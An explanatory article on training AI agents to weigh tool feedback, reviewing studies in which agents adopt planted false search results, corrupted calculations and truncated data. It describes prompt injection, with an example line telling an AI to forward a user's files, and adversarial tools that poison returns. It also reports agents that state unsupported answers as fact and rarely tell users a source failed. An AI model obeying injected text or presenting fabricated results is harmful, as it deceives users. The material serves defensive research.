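# Training agents that learn from environment feedback without trusting it unconditionally

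## What does it mean for an agent to trust its environment?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls tools, reads what comes back and decides what to do next. A tool may be a search engine, a code executor, a database or another model, and whatever it sends back is a *tool return*. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The agent acts on tool returns while it works, and the score determines which habits it keeps while it learns. Either can be wrong, by accident or because someone intended it. An agent's trust in its environment is how far its behaviour, whether its next step or its final answer, depends on what the environment sends.

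### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent how many people live on each square kilometre of Iceland. The harness, which is the program surrounding the model, puts the question and a list of available tools into a prompt. The model writes a request to search for the population and the area. The harness runs the search and appends the result to the prompt, giving a population of about 390,000 and an area of about 103,000 square kilometres. From this longer prompt, the model writes code to divide the population by the area. The harness runs the code and appends the output, 3.8. On the next pass, the model requests no tool and writes an answer for the user, which ends the loop.

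*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt normally contains the whole previous prompt with the latest tool return added at the end, so a wrong figure from the first search remains in the prompt at every later step. If the search page had listed 930,000 because of a transposed digit, the division would still have run without an error and the agent would have answered 9.0. The tool return also arrives as text in the same sequence as the user's request and the developer's rules. Codex labels the items in its opening prompt with roles that have an order of priority, but that order only determines whose instructions prevail and doesn't help the model decide whether a population figure is correct.

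### How reinforcement learning uses a score

A language model first learns to predict text, and often then to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it also learns by trial and error. The model attempts a task, and a *verifier* (a program or another model) judges the attempt and gives it a numerical score, the *reward*. The learning algorithm then changes the model's parameters so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the verifier accepts the final answer or result.

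*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed how much a model can improve through outcome rewards. For mathematics problems, a rule compared the model's final answer with the known one. For programming problems, a compiler checked its code against test cases. The only other reward was for following the required response format. With this training, an early version of the model improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

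The algorithm behind that result, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. The model answers one question several times (16 times for DeepSeek-R1), the verifier assigns each attempt a reward r, and each attempt i then receives an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

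Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose the verifier gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two attempts out of eight are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) puts the share of such groups at 44 percent for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems. It also proves that with right-or-wrong rewards the update on a question scales with the standard deviation of the rewards, so an evenly split group changes the model most.

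GRPO does not check whether the verifier's scores are correct, as Bay and Yearick point out. If the scores are wrong, the same calculation makes wrong answers more likely.

When an agent trains this way, each attempt includes its tool calls. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a search engine to the attempts. The model writes a query between two markers, the system inserts the retrieved passages, and the model continues until it answers or reaches its limit on actions. The reward depends on whether the answer exactly matches a reference string. The training calculation leaves out the retrieved passages, so training adjusts only how the model produces its own queries, reasoning and answer. The passages still influence what the model writes, because it reads them first.

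### Two signals that can be wrong

In the Iceland task, the figure from the search page enters the prompt, and a mistake in it can make that one answer wrong. In the methods just described, the reward never enters the prompt. The algorithm uses it after the attempt to change the parameters, so a mistake in the reward changes what the agent tends to do on tasks it has not yet seen. The reward is no longer used once training ends, but the agent keeps receiving tool returns for as long as anybody uses it.

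The feedback an agent sees during an attempt and the reward for that attempt can both be wrong for the same reason. A code executor that lets an agent try out its program may also run the tests that set the reward, and one bug would then corrupt both. A shared source can also cause this. If the verifier's answer key came from the page with the transposed digit, the attempts that end in 9.0 are rewarded.

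Researchers usually describe this arrangement as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of decision-making in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world. At step t, the world is in state sₜ. The agent receives an observation oₜ, which depends on sₜ without fully revealing it, and chooses an action aₜ. The probabilities of the next state depend on sₜ and aₜ. A separate function R(sₜ, aₜ) assigns the reward. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) uses this model to distinguish agent training from older methods, in which a language model wrote one response to one prompt and the episode ended.

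An agent's observations include what its tools return. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what the agent can't observe: the user's real intent, the actual implementation of every tool, and the current health of every service. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the simple example of an online shop. The agent sees its task and a web page, and writes a search or a click. The environment returns the next page and, separately, the reward.

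The formalism treats observations and rewards differently. Observations may be noisy or incomplete, and an ideal agent would weigh each by its reliability. The reward is correct by definition, since it defines what the agent ought to achieve. A real verifier is someone's attempt to write that goal as a program, and the formalism doesn't cover the case where the attempt falls short. DeepSeek met a version of this problem with learned reward models. In large-scale training, models find ways to score well on them without doing the task well, so DeepSeek did not use them for its reasoning tasks.

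### Loud faults, silent faults and attacks

*Loud faults* are failures that are obvious to the agent. Zhou and colleagues replaced the result of an agent's first tool call with one of six such errors, including a timeout, a refusal for too many requests, a server failure and malformed data. Accuracy fell by roughly 30 percent across the models tested, but a visible error at least gives the agent a reason to try again.

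A *silent fault* is a wrong or incomplete tool return that looks normal. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of the problem using a broken calculator. Given (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator returned 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25, with no error message. A person who expects something around 25 might notice that 205 and −25 are wrong, but would need to check the calculation to catch 21.

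An environment can return wrong results without reporting an error, even when nobody has tampered with it. For *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but slightly mistaken requests to 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query scientific databases. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter, reported success and returned the count for the unfiltered search, which in the worst case was 691 times too large. Some cut a page of results short without notice. Three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, such as a bad year. In all, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one way. The responses were well formed and internally consistent, so an agent could not have detected the error by examining such a response alone. Dip and colleagues had to send further queries to the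 same API to expose it.

Accidental errors, unlike attacks, don't depend on who is asking or how much the answer matters. A database that ignores misnamed filters does so for every user, and its error rate is stable, so one could estimate it and allow for it. An attacker can choose which question to lie about and which lie is most likely to be believed, and can answer correctly until then, so a good record is no longer evidence that the next answer will be honest. Engineers of distributed systems call the worst case, in which a component may send anything at all, a Byzantine fault.

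### Believing and obeying

Text in a tool return can mislead an agent with false statements, or it can contain orders for the agent. A web page about Iceland might include a line telling any AI that reads it to forward the user's files to some address. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and the defence starts with the agent taking instructions only from its developer and its user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the standard advice to treat external content as untrusted data, have ordinary code check every tool call against what the user is allowed to do, and keep human approval for payments and other risky steps.

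An agent could ignore every instruction in tool returns and lose very little, but it can't also ignore the facts in them, because those facts are the reason it uses tools. Even an agent that refused every such instruction could be misled by the page with 930,000 on it, which contains none. The line between instructions and facts sometimes blurs. A false notice that a software package has a new name is a statement in form, but an agent that believes it will install whatever the attacker has put under that name. Permissions can limit the damage, but the agent's mistake was to believe the notice. Learning from an environment without trusting it unconditionally is mostly a problem of deciding what to believe.

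### Calibrated trust

How much should an agent believe? Take a yes/no question of a sort that the agent, working from its own knowledge, gets right 70 percent of the time. A tool gets such questions right 95 percent of the time. Assume the errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. On some particular question the two disagree. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. The tool is right and the agent wrong with probability 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. The agent is right and the tool wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. Given the disagreement, the probability that the tool is right is

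0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035) ≈ 0.89

and the agent should defer. Now let the tool be right only 60 percent of the time. The two products become 0.18 and 0.28, the probability that the tool is right falls to 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39, and the agent should keep its own answer.

The agent is the same in both cases, and the tool return may look the same too, but no fixed level of trust is right for both. If half of an agent's calls reach the good tool and half the poor one, always deferring yields 77.5 percent correct answers, never deferring yields 70, and deferring only to the good tool yields 82.5. *Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with the actual reliability of the signal. It rules out both too much trust and too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) finds that models that use tools to solve mathematics problems sometimes accept wrong results and sometimes ignore correct ones.

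In the yes/no case, the rule is that the agent should defer to the tool whenever the tool is more accurate than the agent's *fallback*, meaning whatever the agent can do after rejecting the tool's output, usually answering from its own knowledge. If the fallback is no better than a coin toss, the agent should believe even the 60 percent tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports this limit in experiments, where rejecting bad evidence helped only if the agent had a reliable fallback.

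The fallback is also more reliable on some questions than on others. The 70 percent is an average that includes questions on which the agent is almost certainly right. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that agents carried plausible false search results into their answers 68 percent of the time. All 14 models in the study could name Laika, without any tool, as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading doctored search results, several switched to Albert II, a monkey whose 1949 rocket flight never reached orbit. A well-calibrated agent would need strong evidence to give up an answer like Laika.

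Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the agent and the tool can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose that when the agent and the 60 percent tool are both wrong, they always give different answers. When they disagree, the tool is then right with probability 0.31, the agent with probability 0.48, and neither with probability 0.21. The agent's answer is still more likely to be right than the tool's, but its chance of being right is below one half. *Abstention*, declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient, therefore starts to look sensible, which it never does when one of the two must be correct.

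If the agent and the 95 percent tool make errors independently, their agreement is strong evidence, and their shared answer to a yes/no question is correct about 98 percent of the time. But a language model may have learned its answer from the same pages that the search engine now returns, in which case counting the agreement as evidence may mean counting one source twice.

These calculations assume that the accuracies are known. In practice, a tool's return doesn't state how accurate the tool is, so the agent has to estimate its reliability from clues such as a strange value, a conflict with something the agent knows well, or a second query that gives a different result. An agent's *default trust* is how far it acts on a signal when it has no evidence for or against that signal. A silent fault like the miscounts that Dip and colleagues found gives no clue in the return itself, so unless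 the agent makes another query, its default trust determines how far it acts on the faulty return.

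## How much do agents believe what their tools return?

One way to measure how much an agent trusts its tools by default is to plant silent faults in them and see which ones reach the final answer. Yang and colleagues planted such faults in three kinds of tool. Their false search results led several models to accept the false claim that Albert II had orbited the Earth.

### False returns from three tools

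The first tool was web search. Agents wrote their own queries to answer 418 factual questions, and a separate model rewrote the results to support a fixed wrong answer. In the main condition, the wrong answer was plausible. For a question about the current German chancellor, for example, it was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The second tool was a *sub-agent*, another language model that summarised papers and novels. The researchers replaced one headline claim in each summary with a false one. The third tool was a code executor, which the agents used on 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a fixed factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

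The *adoption rate* is the share of cases in which the agent carries the corrupted tool return into its final answer. A high rate may only mean that the agent needed the tool, since people give agents tools for questions they can't answer alone. The *override rate* is therefore more telling. It is the adoption rate on items that the agent answers correctly without the tool, which here meant in at least two attempts out of three. The averages over the 14 models, in percent, were:

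| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Even the override rate overstates the fault somewhat. A real code executor almost never prints a wrong sum, so a model that solves 85 percent of such problems unaided would normally be right to defer to it when they disagree. The executor in this experiment was wrong every time, and the agents weren't warned. Part of the 33.5 percent therefore reflects calibrated trust in ordinary code executors.

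That defence doesn't apply when the tool's output is absurd. In another condition, the search results answered an unrelated question, giving "11" as the chancellor of Germany, for example, and agents repeated the answer 12.6 percent of the time. When the executor's numbers were wrong by a factor of 2 to 101, agents still accepted them 24.5 percent of the time, although a rough estimate would have exposed most of the errors.

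Models that were about equally good at arithmetic also differed widely in how often they adopted false results. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano each solved about 94 percent of the problems without the tool, but Gemini adopted 8.3 percent of the plausible false calculations and GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4 percent. Arithmetic ability can't explain a gap that large, so the two models must differ in how readily they defer to the tool. Gemini's advantage was smaller with search results, where its adoption rate was 41.1 percent, still the lowest of the 14 models.

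Errors also compound. In 54 tasks, the agent had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, using one tool for each step. Six models averaged more than 98 percent accuracy when both tools returned correct results. When both results were corrupted, accuracy fell to 26.2 or 19.8 percent, depending on whether the fact came from search or from a sub-agent.

Most of the 14 models are small or cheap versions, so Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on 90 of the questions with four frontier models: Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Adoption ranged from 48.9 to 59.3 percent and override from 33.3 to 40.0 percent. The sample is too small to rank the four (the 95 percent interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6 to 54.5 percent), but all of them often gave up answers they had got right without the tool.

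### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

Two Qwen models in the study expose their full reasoning, which shows that they had usually noticed something wrong when they adopted a false calculation. The larger model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96.0 percent of these runs and contained the correct value in 64.2 percent. For the smaller model, the figures were 87.9 and 73.0 percent.

These percentages count remarks about rounding and formatting as conflicts. They also describe only runs that ended in adoption, so they can't show how often noticing a conflict leads an agent to reject a return. The larger Qwen model adopted just 19.2 percent of the plausible false calculations, so it may well have noticed and rejected many of the others.

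Across search and code, only 4.2 percent of the answers that adopted corrupted content warned the user about it. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, and without it the figure is 1.5 percent. Even an agent that is right to prefer a calculator to its own arithmetic could tell the user that the two disagreed.

Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three open-weight models, recorded just after the code executor's first return. The classifiers separated correct from corrupted returns almost perfectly. The activations therefore contained information about the error before the models answered, but this doesn't prove that the models could use it.

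An agent's expressions of doubt are a poor guide to what it will do. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, described below, Qwen2.5-7B used more hedging language at the first step of runs that later failed, but it still followed the misleading evidence in those runs.

Agents can be much more likely to adopt a false calculation when it comes from a tool than when it comes from the user. Yang and colleagues tested six models and found that agents adopted 40.2 percent of false results from the executor, but only 1.8 percent when the same outputs appeared in the user's message. The source made little difference for search results and summaries. Agents adopted 75.4 percent of false answers from the search tool and 77.4 percent from the user.

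The arithmetic result may partly reflect the experiment's setup, not just a preference for machines over people, because the two conditions also differed in whether the agent had a tool and in how the exchange ran. An agent that has handed a sum to an executor may not work it out again, while one that receives a number from a user may do the sum and find the mismatch. A model can't recalculate who is chancellor, which would explain why search shows no such gap. The Qwen traces suggest that rechecking doesn't fully explain the arithmetic result, since those models often had the right value in their reasoning and still reported the executor's. Some extra deference to the executor probably remains, but the experiment can't measure how much.

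### When a tool is worse than no tool

Override rates measure how often a bad tool turns right answers into wrong ones. They don't show whether the agent would have done better overall without the tool's evidence, and neither do most robustness tests, because they compare only good returns with bad ones. Zhang and colleagues compared faithful returns, misleading returns, and returns with no evidence about the task, which left the agent to rely on what it already knew. They kept the prompt, possible actions, eight-step limit and decoding settings the same, so only the content of the returns changed.

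The main test used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The F1 score measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, up to 100. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with clean tool returns, 22.3 with no feedback and 4.7 with misleading returns.

The agent scored 40.1 points lower with misleading returns than with a good tool. The no-feedback condition divides that loss into two parts: 22.5 points that a good tool would have added, and 17.6 points that the agent would have scored with no evidence at all. Zhang and colleagues call the second loss *value inversion*, meaning that access to the tool has become a handicap. GPT-4o showed it more strongly, scoring 65.8 with a good tool, 52.7 with no feedback and 2.8 with misleading returns.

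These figures also give a rough idea of how bad a tool must be before an agent should do without it. Suppose the tool misleads throughout on a fraction p of tasks, regardless of their difficulty, and works properly on the rest. Qwen2.5-7B's average score is then

44.8(1 − p) + 4.7p

which equals the no-feedback score of 22.3 when p = 22.5 / 40.1 ≈ 0.56. For GPT-4o the same calculation gives 13.1 / 63.0 ≈ 0.21. GPT-4o knows more of the answers already, so it gains less from a good tool and loses more to a bad one, and a much smaller share of bad returns is enough to cancel the benefit.

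False belief explains only part of the collapse under misleading returns. The misleading paragraphs on HotpotQA were real text about the wrong subject, and many contained no answer for the agent to adopt. GPT-4o used 7.81 of its eight steps on average in this condition, so it mostly kept searching. An agent that expects the next search to succeed after several have failed also trusts the tool too much, but the remedy in that case is to stop searching and answer from memory.

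A smaller experiment comes closer to showing false belief, because its tool, a calculator, really did return false results. On 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B got 83 percent right with a working calculator, 52 percent with no feedback, and 14 percent with a calculator that shifted whole-number results by about 10 percent. The three conditions ranked in the same order as before.

Value inversion largely disappears if the tool recovers. When only the first search led to a wrong page and later searches worked, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, well above its score with no feedback and not far below its score with clean feedback. A page about the wrong subject doesn't answer the question, so the agent has a reason to search again, and the next search returns the evidence it lacked. A persistently misleading tool never returns that evidence. In a separate test, corrupting only the first search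 result accounted for a large share of Qwen2.5-7B's losses but hurt GPT-4o much less. That result is somewhat at odds with the recovery to 39.1, and the harm from one early error probably depends on what replaces the missing evidence.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* tests recovery by taking successful HotpotQA runs, replacing one tool return that the answer depended on, and letting the agent continue with tools that work correctly. Across 3,175 such runs, with three models and six kinds of error, the agents still reached the right answer 87.5 percent of the time. In 54.8 percent of the runs, they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. They often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but usually failed to notice wrong evidence that read fluently.

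The 87.5 percent is a favourable estimate, because the runs include only questions that the agent had already answered correctly with good tools. When the agent gives the right answer without reporting that a source failed, the reader doesn't learn of the failure, and the same source may mislead the next agent.

### Why one false document can be enough

In the recovery experiments, the truth was available after the error, and the agents usually found it. Agents mostly failed on *DRNoise* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks, even though the truth is available there too.

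Each task has two chains of records that lead to the same answer, though no single record contains it. For one question, the agent has to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. This requires matching suppliers to certificates and then comparing planned with actual arrivals. The correct answer is Brindle Components. The misleading condition adds only one document to the collection, a short trade-press review that names Orison Fabrication.

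Without the added document, four of the five models solved 82 to 96 percent of the tasks. With it, their accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points. Depending on the model, they now gave the planted false answer on 72.6 to 98.1 percent of the tasks they had solved before. The fifth model, Qwen3-32B, lost only 7.3 points, but it had solved just 13 percent of the tasks without the document, so its accuracy could not fall much further. It gave the planted answer on 61.3 percent of the tasks it had solved.

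Part of the explanation is in GPT-5.4's search logs. In every misleading run it retrieved at least one true record as well as the false review. But it searched 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1, and the share of runs in which it retrieved a complete chain fell from 45 to 16 percent. When the prompt contained all the records along with the false review, GPT-5.4 answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. This suggests that it could weigh the records against the review when it had them all, but when it had to search for them, it tended to stop once it had something that looked like an answer.

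This also helps to reconcile DRNoise with the recoveries on HotpotQA. An irrelevant page doesn't answer the question, so the agent keeps looking, whereas a direct false answer gives it a reason to stop. HotpotQA also asks about facts that a model may remember from training, and GPT-4o scored 52.7 there with no evidence. DRNoise asks about invented details, such as a fictional supplier's March deliveries, so the agent has no remembered answer that would make it doubt a false one. Stopping early doesn't explain every failure, however, because in two of three runs that the researchers examined closely, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it.

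The type of document mattered somewhat, but less than it should if agents judged documents by their likely reliability. GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer on 54.3 percent of the tasks it had solved before when the false claim appeared in a hedged, anonymous forum post, compared with 84.0 percent when it appeared in the trade review. Presenting the claim as an official audit report did not raise the rate further, at 82.7 percent.

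Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, tested style more systematically. They built Potemkin, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. In one set of tests, agents had to decide whether 150 claims were true or false. Each search returned ten passages, and the attack made some of them misleading. Without the attack, 7.9 percent of verdicts were wrong. The error rate rose to 40.2 percent with one misleading passage in ten, 55.8 percent with three and 57.9 percent with five. Controlling a tenth of the results therefore had most of the effect of controlling half. These rates leave out abstentions, so they count only cases where an agent committed to a wrong verdict.

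Passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents most often, 54.8 percent of the time. Formal passages full of citations and statistics misled them 42.4 percent of the time, and informal rumours 36.9 percent. A further test kept each claim the same and changed only how confidently it was worded. Agents wrongly rejected 14.5 percent of true claims when the wording was cautious and 6.8 percent when it was confident, but cautious wording did not make false claims easier to detect. The agents were responding to confidence, which had little to do with truth, and this worked most against honest scientific writing, which tends to be cautious.

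Zhan and colleagues also tested traps that work without the agent believing anything false. They added fake papers that cite one another in a circle to a real citation network, so that an agent following references would waste its steps. GPT-4o entered the circle in 94.6 percent of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3 percent. Llama 3 70B entered it in only 5.6 percent because it hardly ever followed references. It did so in eight runs and entered the circle in seven of them. An agent that rarely uses its tools will appear robust in any of these experiments.

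### Incomplete data

The false returns described so far contained a wrong statement or the wrong document. A return can also be accurate but leave out half of the data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks on a real file system with working databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault. They classified each of the 2,100 runs as a correct answer, an honest failure (the agent reports that it couldn't get the data, or gives no result) or a fabrication (a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact).

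The fabrication rate depended heavily on the kind of fault. When the tool refused permission, 78.1 percent of runs ended in honest failure and 15.3 percent in fabrication. When the tool returned part of the data and reported success, 38.3 percent ended in fabrication. In one case, an agent received a truncated file with half of the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows" when the true total was $48,750.

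"Fabrication" is a slightly misleading word for that, because the agent invented nothing. It correctly summed the rows it had, but assumed it had them all. Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*, and several of their results support the idea. When they varied only the content of the return, keeping the tool and the point of failure fixed, partial data led to fabrication in 35.2 percent of runs, compared with 16.0 percent for an explicit denial. When a return was partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91 percent of runs. When agents didn't write out their reasoning before each action, the fabrication rate on partial data rose from 38 to 52 percent, so some of their caution seems to come from thinking about what they have received.

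Telling the agents never to make up a value reduced fabrication after explicit errors but not on partial data, where the agent doesn't know that anything is missing. A supervising program that compared final answers with tool outputs cut fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 percent overall. On partial data it cut fabrication only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent, because a total computed from half of the rows is consistent with the rows that the agent received.

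### Do more capable models believe less?

One study suggests that larger models trust their tools more. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) asked agents to sort scientific papers into 40 subject classes. The agents could call a graph neural network, a model that predicts a paper's class from its text and from the papers it is linked to by citation. The study planted no errors, because the network already makes many. Among versions of Qwen2.5, agreement between the agent's answer and the network's rose from 60 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 97 percent at 3 billion and 98 percent at 7 billion. A second function flagged papers on which the network was likely to be wrong, but in 83 percent of cases the largest agent called the network once and did not check for a flag.

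This is weaker evidence of blind trust than it seems, because the prompt told the agents to consult their tools before answering, and the network was more accurate than the agents. Depending on the group of papers, the network was right 30 to 71 percent of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter agent was right 16 to 42 percent of the time when working from the text alone. An agent that had to use one policy for every paper would do well to trust the network over its own reading.

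An ideal chooser, picking for each paper whichever available method happened to be right, would have gained another 12 to 22 percentage points of accuracy. Wang and Vemuri recovered at most about a third of that gain when they tried to predict the best method from observable features, so most of it may be unattainable for any agent that has only those features. The pattern is also partly specific to Qwen. Mistral and OLMo models of about the same size agreed with the network only 53 and 60 percent of the time, and departing from it made them less accurate.

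Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted false returns less often. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 passed on 61.4 percent of the false claims from its sub-agent, while the 31-billion version passed on 22.5 percent. OpenAI's two open-weight models were among the exceptions, with the larger one adopting slightly more of the false calculations. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, the choice of model mattered most: GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 percent of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71 to 78 percent. But Kaynar and colleagues found that the type of fault explained 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as the model did.

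Capability may affect agreement with tools in two ways, which would explain most of these results. First, very small models can't use a tool reliably, and their agreement with it rises as they become able to. This is the most likely explanation for the increase Wang and Vemuri found, which happens almost entirely between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Second, larger models know more, so they more often have a correct answer to compare with a false tool result. This should help with well-known facts, and the frontier models' override rates of 33 to 40 percent are lower than the main group's average of 56 percent, though the two tests differ in size and method.

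Some of these results come from old or small models, so their exact percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Zhang and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues tested models from 2024, and Wang and Vemuri tested nothing above about 7 billion parameters. DRNoise used newer models, as did Yang and colleagues. Kaynar and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 alongside the newer DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. None of these last three studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

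Greater capability has helped least where the model has no knowledge of its own to compare with what the tool returns. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest fabrication rate of the four agents, at 5.5 percent of all runs, but it fabricated in 27.2 percent of runs with partial data.

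## How does reinforcement learning set an agent's default trust?

Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for right answers, whether or not it had good reason to believe what it read. If the tools are reliable during training, an agent that accepts every tool output does about as well as one that checks, and usually needs fewer steps. Even when every reward is correct, training can therefore produce a default trust that suits the training tools but is too high for less reliable tools the agent uses later.

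### When checking pays

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how. During training, a tool return is right with probability q. The agent can accept the return, in which case its answer is right whenever the return is, or it can check first, for instance with a second search. A check repairs a wrong return with probability d and costs c, in the same units as the reward of 1 for a right answer. Compared with accepting every return, checking changes the expected reward by

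(1 − q)d − c

so it pays only if (1 − q)d is greater than c.

Suppose that the training tool is right 98 percent of the time, and that a check repairs 60 percent of errors but lowers the reward by 0.02. The expected gain from checking is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, which is less than the penalty, so reinforcement learning trains the agent to stop checking. If the agent is then deployed with a tool that is right only 80 percent of the time, the expected gain rises to 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12, well above the penalty. But the agent is no longer learning, so it keeps accepting what the tool returns and is right 80 percent of the time, when checking would have made it right 92 percent of the time. With this penalty and repair rate, the agent learns to keep checking only if the training tool is wrong more than one time in thirty. If the training tool is never wrong, a check has nothing to repair and can't increase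 the reward, however small the penalty.

Checking a tool's return can lower an agent's reward. Some developers deduct a little for each tool call. Even when the reward depends only on the final answer, a check can keep the agent from getting it right, either by making it doubt a correct return or by using up a limited number of steps. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) gives an example in which further searching didn't help. The question was where the composer of the song "A House Is Not a Motel" had died. Three agents identified the composer, a rock musician named Arthur Lee, and then came across a British politician of the same name. Two of them gave the politician's place of death. The third, Search-R1, kept sending overlapping queries until it reached its limit of four searches, and gave no answer. An outcome reward would score all three at zero, so training would not have favoured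 the agent that kept looking.

GRPO makes the habit of checking harder to learn, because a group of attempts with equal rewards provides no learning signal. Suppose that the environment returns the same information to all eight attempts at a question, that the agent checks it in one attempt out of ten, and that checking carries no penalty. On 98 percent of questions, the information is right and all eight attempts succeed, with or without a check. On the other 2 percent, an attempt succeeds only if the agent checks and the check works, which happens with probability 0.06. The chance that at least one of the eight succeeds is then 1 − 0.94⁸ ≈ 0.39. Fewer than one group in a hundred (0.02 × 0.39 ≈ 0.008) therefore contains any evidence that checking helps, and this share falls further as the agent checks less.

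A deduction for each call also counts for more under GRPO than its size suggests. Suppose all eight attempts in a group are right and one of them loses 0.02 for an extra call. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is tiny here, so that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer in the group.

Developers could reward the steps of a search as well as its result. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on three models and found that the simplest outcome reward did as well as the alternatives or better in most settings. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), however, describes agents trained on outcome rewards alone that sometimes answered without searching, repeated a query or sent an empty one. Those runs found less evidence and produced fewer right answers.

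### Trained search agents and repeated false claims

If the checking model is right, an agent that learned from a reliable search engine should tend to accept the first answer it finds. Yang, Zeng and Li tested search agents for this tendency as groundwork for their own training method. They used *echoes*, which are copies or paraphrases of a claim that add no independent evidence.

The agents searched 21 million passages of Wikipedia, the same collection that Search-R1 used in training. Each search returned three passages, and an agent could search up to four times. Each of the 1,114 test questions required facts from more than one article and had a known primary passage that stated the answer. A language model wrote short pages that asserted a plausible wrong answer without any support. The researchers added one, three or eight paraphrases of this claim to the collection and left the primary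 passage in place. They also made true versions by putting the right answer into the same text, so that agents could not identify the false pages by their style. A simple classifier based on word frequencies was only somewhat better than chance at telling true from false.

One question was when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. The correct answer was 1887, the year William Randolph Hearst did so, but the planted pages gave 1890. Search-R1 searched once for Flannery, received three of the planted pages, and answered 1890 without looking up Hearst.

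The main measure was *conditional deference*, which is how often an agent switched to the planted answer on questions it answered correctly with the clean collection. Search-R1 switched on 48 percent of these questions with one echo and on 66 percent with eight. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, switched on 61 percent with eight. The larger 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did no better, switching on 63 percent.

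The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies deference, but the evidence for this is mixed. Qwen2.5-7B answered only about 200 of the questions correctly with the clean collection, and Search-R1 about 300, so a five-point gap is little more than one standard error. In another comparison, which ran seven released search agents under their own prompts, Search-R1 deferred on 69.1 percent of questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 58.8 percent. But the least deferential of the seven agents deferred on 58.6 percent, about as often as Qwen2.5-7B.

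Yang, Zeng and Li also trained their own models, rewarding answers that exactly matched the reference. With eight echoes, deference in the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen was 63 to 69 percent, depending on the run. After training, deference rose from 62.5 to 71.5 percent in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen but fell from 70.0 to 66.7 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. With a single echo, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen deferred on 35.2 percent of questions after training, down from 41.9 percent before. GRPO's peculiarities can't explain Search-R1's behaviour either, because the released version was trained with PPO, an older algorithm that doesn't compare attempts within a group.

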